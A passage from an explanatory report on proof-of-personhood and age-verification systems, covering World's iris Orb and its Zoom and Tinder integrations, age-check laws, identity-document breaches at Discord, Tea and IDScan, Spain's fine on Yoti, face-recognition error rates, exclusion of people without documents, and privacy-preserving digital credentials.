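The court gave World seven days to delete the Kenyan data under the commissioner's supervision. The commissioner confirmed the deletion more than eight months later, in a notice dated 20 January 2026, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). Kagonye (2026), in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*, quotes the notice as covering "all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens". This is the clearest case of a government making World give up data. World could still resume scanning in Kenya, since the judgment bars it only without an adequate impact assessment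 and registration, or with consent obtained through cryptocurrency.

If the company had already trained its software on a person's photographs, deleting the photographs would not change what the software had learned from them.

### Tinder, Zoom and the office

By 2026 World was looking for users through established companies. In April it announced partnerships with the dating app Tinder and the video-call service Zoom. Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, told Axios that World ID works more like a replacement for CAPTCHAs than a traditional identity system (*Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). World ID now has three levels of verification, and each company that uses it chooses the level: a selfie, a government identity document, or an iris scan at an Orb.

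A selfie can show that somebody was present, but World relies on the iris comparison to check a newcomer against everyone enrolled. Two sites that both say they verify humans with World ID could therefore offer very different protection against a person with thirty accounts, depending on which check they require.

An Orb credential, the strongest level of World ID verification, would show that a Tinder user is a person with only one World ID, but by itself it would not show that the profile photographs are of that person or that the person is looking for a relationship. Romance scammers are usually human and could pass the check.

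The Zoom product addresses the photograph problem. When someone joins a call, it checks that their video, a live selfie and the Orb's photograph all show the same person. Zoom (2026) says the comparison happens on the user's device and that neither Zoom nor the other participants receive the data. If the images match, a badge appears on the person's video tile. A host can also require the check before admitting anyone, or ask a participant to repeat it during the call.

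World promotes the product by citing a 2024 case in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call where everyone else was a deepfake. The check would make that fraud much harder. A criminal using a deepfake of the finance director would fail it because the face on screen would not match the criminal's own enrolment photograph.

But the badge doesn't certify a name. Nusca describes it as a signal that participants are who they claim to be, whereas Zoom claims only that a participant is human and matches their enrolment. An employee who knows the finance director's face can be fairly sure who is on the call if that face has a badge. An employee meeting a supplier for the first time would learn only that the supplier's face is real. A swindler using his own face and a false name would also get a badge.

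One check also keeps the badge active on a Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days, according to Torpey. With the 30-day setting, a criminal who took over an account three weeks after its owner passed the check might still appear with the badge. A company that wants to protect large payments should ask for a new check on each call about one.

World made the product generally available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026 and named five launch partners: Bain Capital, OpenExchange, Outtake, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. According to Torpey, Bain Capital's cryptocurrency arm took part in a $135 million sale of World's token in May 2025 and joined a $52.5 million sale led by Pantera in July 2026. World presented the product as part of a package for banks but named no bank as a customer. Investors may well use the product because they believe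 in it, but their adoption is weak evidence that firms with no stake want it.

### When an employer offers the scan

In its sales material, World proposes placing an Orb in the client's office so that any employee can enrol. Nusca reports that the companies decide when to require proof and may reserve it for sensitive calls. Employers in the pilot group don't have to pay staff to enrol, the way World paid people in Kenya, because they already decide what their employees' jobs involve.

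The Kenyan claimants proposed a useful test of consent, which is whether a person could refuse or withdraw it without losing anything. An employee's consent can fail this test in several ways even if no one gives an order.

| The employer's rule | What an employee who refuses loses |
|---|---|
| Anyone may enrol, and no meeting requires it | Little, though colleagues can see who has no badge |
| Calls that approve payments require it | Those calls, and perhaps the part of the job that depends on them |
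| All meetings with clients require it | Most of the work in a sales or advisory job |
| All meetings require it | In practice, the job |

Only the top row comes close to a free choice, and even there the badge puts pressure on people who don't have one, because everyone on the call can see it, including those who don't use World. If nine of ten people in a team have badges, the tenth may have to tell her manager about a religious objection, an eye condition or a distrust of Sam Altman.

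An employer could make refusal easier by offering another check that gives the same access. Before a large transfer, a colleague could call the finance director back on a number from the company directory. This takes a few minutes, requires no biometric data, and would probably have stopped the Arup fraud. The employer could also keep badges off ordinary calls and avoid recording who declined.

It is also unclear why an employer needs iris scans. The face comparison on Zoom doesn't use the iris code, and a firm already knows how many people work for it and who they are. It could take the photographs for the comparison itself. World's version does keep the photograph on the employee's phone instead of in a personnel database, and it lets another company trust the enrolment without trusting the employer. But these advantages justify a signed photograph more clearly than they justify a permanent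 entry in a worldwide iris-recognition system.

An employee who changes jobs leaves her work Zoom account and its badge behind, but the shares of her iris code stay in World's system unless World erases them at her request. BayLDA ordered World to provide that right to erasure.

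## Identity documents and face scans: breaches, errors and exclusion

Few people have looked into an Orb, but many more have photographed a passport or filmed their face to keep using an ordinary app, usually because a law required the platform to check their age.

### How age laws brought in the checks

Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that allow pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to keep children away from it. Sites can check a user's age with a face scan, an identity document or a credit card, but the regulator, Ofcom, doesn't accept ticking a box to declare that you are over 18. Reddit, which hosts adult communities among others, began checking British users' ages that month.

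Australia went further on 10 December 2025, when it barred under-16s from holding accounts on the largest social networks. Platforms may choose how to check ages, but they can't make government ID the only option. Perrino (2026), in *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that most other governments prefer rules on platform design to outright bans.

*Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)* (State of Surveillance, 2026) counts 27 US states that require age checks on adult sites. The checks are now moving to social media. In October, two federal appeals courts allowed Florida and Georgia to enforce laws restricting young people's access (Mullin, 2026, *Two States Can Now Restrict Social Media Access*). California has three more laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) describes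 them alongside New York's new rules.

New York's rules, which start on 25 January, require platforms to confirm that a user is an adult before sending notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. or showing an algorithmic feed, according to *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026). Users who don't confirm can stay on the platform, but they see only posts from accounts they have chosen, in a set order. Platforms that accept government ID must also offer another method, and the rules limit what data platforms may collect and keep.

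Age checks also partly verify that a user is human. The software looks for depth and movement to confirm that the face is live, which stops a teenager from simply holding up a photograph of his father. A platform that already pays for this can easily use it on suspected bots too. Reddit lists government ID as a last resort for these accounts, and World accepts documents at one of its verification levels.

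No law in force in December 2026 appears to require platforms to check that users are human, as opposed to checking their age. The British, Australian and American age laws don't cover the question, and the European and Californian bot rules put the duty to disclose bots on whoever supplies or runs them. China's registration rules come closest, because somebody has to present a real identity, but they are meant to establish who that person is. A platform that demands a passport from accounts it suspects are bots therefore can't defend the demand as compliance with the law.

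### One check, step by step

Suppose Ana lives in Britain and wants to read an adult community on Reddit. Reddit uses Persona, an American identity-verification company, to check users' ages there, and described the process when it introduced the checks.

1. Reddit sends Ana to Persona, which offers her a choice between a selfie and a photograph of an identity document.
2. If she takes the selfie, software estimates her age from her face. If she photographs her passport, software checks that it looks genuine and reads her date of birth.
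3. Persona tells Reddit the result. Reddit stores that result and her date of birth, but doesn't receive the photograph.
4. Persona deletes the photograph within seven days. It doesn't learn which communities she reads.

Ana has to trust both companies about the last two steps. Persona has to worry about the second, since image generators can produce a convincing picture of a passport. A stronger method is to have a phone read the chip in a modern passport by radio. The chip holds the owner's details with the issuing state's digital signature, which a forger can't produce. LinkedIn offers this check through Persona, but the check excludes anyone with an older document or a phone that can't read chips.

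Discord at first planned to let users confirm their age only with a face scan or an ID scan. After users objected, it delayed its worldwide launch and added other methods. In September 2026, Discord said that it would estimate most users' age groups from their accounts and that more than 90 percent would never have to confirm their age. Discord has about 200 million monthly users, so almost 20 million might still have to.

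| Method on Discord | Who receives what | Does it show that a person is there? |
|---|---|---|
| Account signals | Discord looks at the account's age and the kinds of groups it has joined, but not at messages | No; a bot with an old account could pass |
| Credit card | Stripe, a payments company, checks the card and keeps its last four digits | Hardly; software can type in a card number |
| Apple or Google age range | Discord learns an age group, not a birth date | No |
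| Face age estimate | The scan has to stay on the user's device | Yes, at that moment, if the camera picture is genuine |
| Identity document | A vendor receives an image of the document | Only if the vendor also checks a live face |

The age checks that reveal least about a user are nearly useless for detecting AI agents. An adult's account or card is reasonable evidence that the user is an adult, but an agent can use both. A platform that wanted to turn its age checks into humanness checks would have to use the methods in the last two rows.

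### What leaked

Discord said in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that an intruder had compromised a contractor, 5CA, and might have obtained photographs of government IDs from about 70,000 users. According to Discord, 5CA had used the photographs to review appeals about age, but 5CA denied handling any IDs for the company. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reported that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs.

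The intruder had access for no more than about two days, from 20 to 22 September 2025, according to a notice Discord filed in Massachusetts. The stolen support records could include a user's name, email address, IP address and Discord username as well as the ID. The thief could identify the people whose IDs were taken without matching writing styles, because their pseudonyms and legal names were in the same file.

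The leak also came from the appeals process, which is meant to correct mistakes. When people appeal a platform's judgment that they are too young, a human reviewer needs evidence, such as a passport. A platform can therefore delete every face scan immediately and still accumulate passports in its customer-service software.

Tea, an app on which women warn one another about men they have dated, asked new members to prove that they were women. In July 2025 it leaked about 72,000 images, including some 13,000 selfies and ID photographs from those checks (Fortune, 2025). The images came from people who had joined before February 2024. Willison, in *Official statement from Tea on their data leak*, traces the leak to an old, unprotected storage folder and notes that many photographs recorded where the user had taken them. Some of these women had written about men they feared, and the images collected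 to verify them put them at risk from those men.

Tea said it had kept the images to meet law-enforcement requirements about cyberbullying. Companies often keep documents for reasons like this, which a rule against "unnecessary" storage might well allow.

A much larger leak followed in September 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) found a criminal service selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. Smalley (2026) reports that IDScan, a Louisiana firm that checks IDs for banks, gun shops and cannabis retailers, confirmed a breach three days later, in a notice with an instruction to search engines not to list it. The company did not say how many people the breach affected.

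Most of IDScan's clients check people in person, which weakens the comparison between uploading a document and showing one in a shop. Many shops now scan the card, and the customer cannot know how long the copy will be kept.

### Spain's fine on Yoti

Companies can also break the law without losing any data. In March 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the British firm Yoti €950,000 over its Digital ID app, which stores a verified identity on a phone so the user can prove their age or name. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) breaks down the fine.

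The largest part, €500,000, was for processing biometric data without a valid legal basis. Article 9 of the GDPR, Europe's main data-protection law, forbids organisations from using biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Yoti argued that its scan only authenticated users, confirming that the same person had returned. The AEPD answered that Yoti stored a template, a set of measurements of the face, and compared a new scan with it whenever someone changed a PIN or recovered an account. World made a similar argument about iris codes in Bavaria, also without success.

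Another €250,000 was for keeping data too long. Yoti kept face templates for the life of an account, location data for five years, and images of documents it suspected of fraud for up to two years. The last €200,000 was for a pre-ticked consent box covering research and development.

Yoti appealed its GDPR fine to Spain's High Court and doesn't have to pay while the case continues, according to *Digital wallet Yoti sees Spanish GDPR fine temporarily suspended* (Lauwereys and Brandstätter, 2026). Yoti still removed its app from Spanish app stores on 10 September. It said that satisfying the regulator would mean removing the biometric protections "at the heart of our app". Existing users can keep the app but won't receive updates. Only users can delete their accounts, because Yoti can't access them.

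Yoti has a point about security. The stored template ties the credential to its owner, and without a face check, a thief who knew the PIN could use somebody else's identity. But Yoti could let anyone who refused the template recover their account by scanning their passport again. This would be slower, and would fail only against a thief who also had the passport. The court may yet decide that the law doesn't require Yoti to offer this alternative.

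### One vendor for several platforms

In February 2026, the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group objected to how many platforms had chosen Persona. Its *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system* (2026) lists Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn and the games platform Roblox. It also notes that the venture fund of Peter Thiel, co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, led two Persona funding rounds worth $350 million in total.

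The ownership complaint is weak on its own, because investors don't normally see a company's customer records, and Open Rights Group gives no evidence that Thiel's fund did. The larger concern is that many platforms use the same vendor. A vendor that receives Ana's face from a games site, a professional network and a forum could link her three accounts, even if each platform knew of only one. The complaint doesn't show that Persona does this, but users have only the company's contracts and policies to assure them that it doesn't.

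Open Rights Group wants users to be able to choose among accredited vendors. It also wants alternatives to biometric checks and clear limits on storing data, sharing it and training models on it. Choosing among vendors would help Ana keep her accounts separate, but it would also spread documents across more companies, any of which might leak them.

Discord changed course within days, announcing that face age estimation must happen entirely on the user's device and that Persona "did not meet that bar", according to EFF (2026), the American digital-rights group. Keeping the scan on the device solves most of the concentration problem, since the vendor has nothing to link.

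### How often the checks are wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face software from many companies, reported in 2024 that the average error of age-estimation programs had fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 years over a decade. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

An average error of three years is a problem near the age limit. Sites can reduce this problem by requiring users to look well over 18, as British shops do when they ask anyone who appears under 25 for ID. The table shows the effect, assuming errors are normally distributed with an average size of 3.1 years and no bias towards older or younger ages.

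| Real age | Passes if the estimate must be 18 or over | Passes if it must be 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 1% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 10% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 90% |

Good commercial products are more accurate than this on teenagers, but they face the same trade-off. A strict threshold keeps out nearly all 17-year-olds but also sends nine in ten 20-year-olds to another check, which is often a document. Face estimation can therefore reduce the number of passports vendors collect, but they would still collect many.

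Australia's age limit is harder to prove you meet, because few 16-year-olds have a driving licence. In a trial for the Australian government, reported in 2025, facial age estimation wrongly rejected 8.5 percent of 16-year-olds and 2.6 percent of 17-year-olds. At that rate, a platform that scanned 300,000 people aged 16 would wrongly turn away about 25,500, and many of them would have trouble proving their age another way.

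Document checks usually compare the photograph with a live selfie, and the software can wrongly reject the real owner or accept a stranger. NIST tested 189 programs in 2019 and found that many accepted strangers 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Rates of wrongly rejecting the owner varied much less between groups. The best programs showed small differences, and the software has improved since, so the gap at any one vendor might be much smaller.

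When a vendor compares one selfie with one passport, wrongly matching two people mostly makes fraud easier. A stolen passport would be easier for someone else to use if it belonged to a black woman. When a platform searches a database of faces to make sure that each person has only one account, the same mistake shuts out honest newcomers. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons for one group and once in 100,000 for another. With 10,000 faces in the database, it would wrongly reject about 1 percent of newcomers from the first group and 10 percent from the second. Error rates that are acceptable for age checks may therefore be too high for uniqueness checks.

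### People who cannot pass

The World Bank's recent estimates suggest that between 800 and 850 million people have no official identification, most of them in Africa and South Asia. Many are children whose births were never registered. Other people have documents that have expired or that a foreign vendor doesn't recognise. In *When No ID Means No Internet*, York and Lalwani (2026) argue that the usual debate about giving up a little privacy to protect children overlooks these people's right to information.

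Transgender people often have identity documents that no longer describe them. In the 2015 US Transgender Survey, 68 percent of respondents had no ID showing both the name and the gender they preferred. A face scan may also fail to match a passport photograph taken before the person's appearance changed, and the person then has to explain why to a stranger in customer support. Someone who uses a new name on a forum but has their old name in their passport would reveal their history to the vendor by passing the check.

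Liveness tests are difficult for some disabled people to pass. Software that asks a user to blink, smile or turn their head may reject someone with facial paralysis, and a blind user may struggle to keep their face inside a frame on the screen. *Wired* reported in October 2025 that verification systems had rejected people with facial differences. Few vendors publish failure rates for disabled users, so outsiders cannot tell how common these failures are.

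The harm of exclusion depends on what people lose. A New Yorker who fails an age check will get a chronological feed, which some people prefer. On Discord, an adult who can't confirm their age loses access to adult spaces but can still message friends. People normally have to pass a humanness check to post, so anyone who fails it can't take part. On the hypothetical forum described earlier, the bot detector wrongly flagged 1,960 people. If one in twenty of them couldn't pass a document check, 98 real members would be unable to post.

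### The defenders' reply

Defenders of identity checks mostly accept that vendors have kept too much data, and they propose deletion rules, audits and checks that reveal only one fact about a person.

Deleting documents quickly reduces the number a breach can expose. A vendor that checks 5,000 documents a day holds about 35,000 at any time if it deletes them after a week, and more than 3.6 million if it keeps them for two years. But the companies above had reasons to keep documents, such as appeals, suspected fraud or police requests. The Australian trial also found that some vendors were preparing to keep records for regulators who had not asked for them. A law therefore needs to set a time limit for each of these purposes, instead of requiring only that companies keep no more than necessary.

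A vendor that enforces uniqueness also can't delete everything, because it has to recognize people who have already enrolled. It could delete the passport image and keep only a hash of the passport number. But if passport numbers have nine digits, a thief could hash all billion possibilities in seconds and recover every number. To prevent this, the vendor would have to include a secret key in the hash and store the key separately. It would also need a way to recognize people whose passport numbers change when they renew.

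Audits have a weaker record. When Discord announced its 2025 breach, it promised to continue its frequent audits of contractors' systems. A certificate can also be based on the wrong criteria. About two weeks after the Spanish fine, a British minister told Parliament that Yoti's app was certified under the government's framework for digital identity services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Yoti* (2026). The two authorities applied different rules, so both could be right, but a user who saw the certificate would not have learned that a regulator considered the face template unlawful.

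The strongest response is to stop sending identity documents to platforms and their vendors. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, cites the IDScan breach as a reason to adopt digital credentials that protect privacy. In July 2025, the European Commission published a design for one, an app that proves a person is over 18. The user shows an identity card or logs in through a bank once, and the app receives a batch of single-use tokens. Each adult site gets one unlinkable token that shows only that the user is old enough. The Commission has also planned for zero-knowledge proofs.

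Identity wallets extend this to other facts. Spain's MiDNI app lets people choose how much of their national identity card to show. Think Digital Partners (2026) reports that since 1 April 2026 organisations that need identification have had to accept the app like the physical card. MiDNI relies on codes that a server validates in real time, so whoever runs the server might be able to see when people use their identity. The Commission's age app avoids this by issuing tokens in advance.

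If sites adopted these tools, a breach like Discord's would expose far less. The site would hold a list of accounts marked "over 18", and the state or bank that issued the proof already had the person's details. This is a good reason to prefer the app to uploads wherever a law requires an age check.

It does little for people who are excluded. Ana needs a recent phone and a document or bank account that the issuer accepts. Under European law, wallets must be voluntary and people without one must not be at a disadvantage. But on many sites the alternative would be to upload a document, so the people least able to get a wallet would bear most of the remaining risk of leaks.

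The tools may also make it easier for sites to ask for more personal information, as Balsa and Shvartzshnaider feared in 2023. In *Hackers Expose The Massive Surveillance Stack Hiding Inside Your "Age Verification" Check* (2026), Techdirt argues that the software behind age checks can also be capable of much wider surveillance. Techdirt has campaigned against age verification for years, and this capability doesn't prove that any platform used it. Still, a wallet holds a name as well as an age, and a site could ask for the name by adding one line to its request. European rules require sites to register and declare which facts they will ask for. If regulators have enough staff to read those declarations, they could use them to refuse, for example, a home-repair forum that wants legal names.

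The age app also can't replace a humanness check. If Ana's batch contains thirty tokens, she could use them to open thirty accounts on one forum, and her AI agent could post from all of them. The forum couldn't detect this, because the designers made the tokens so that nobody can link them. To limit her to one account, the designers would have to add a nullifier, which would turn the age proof into a personhood credential.
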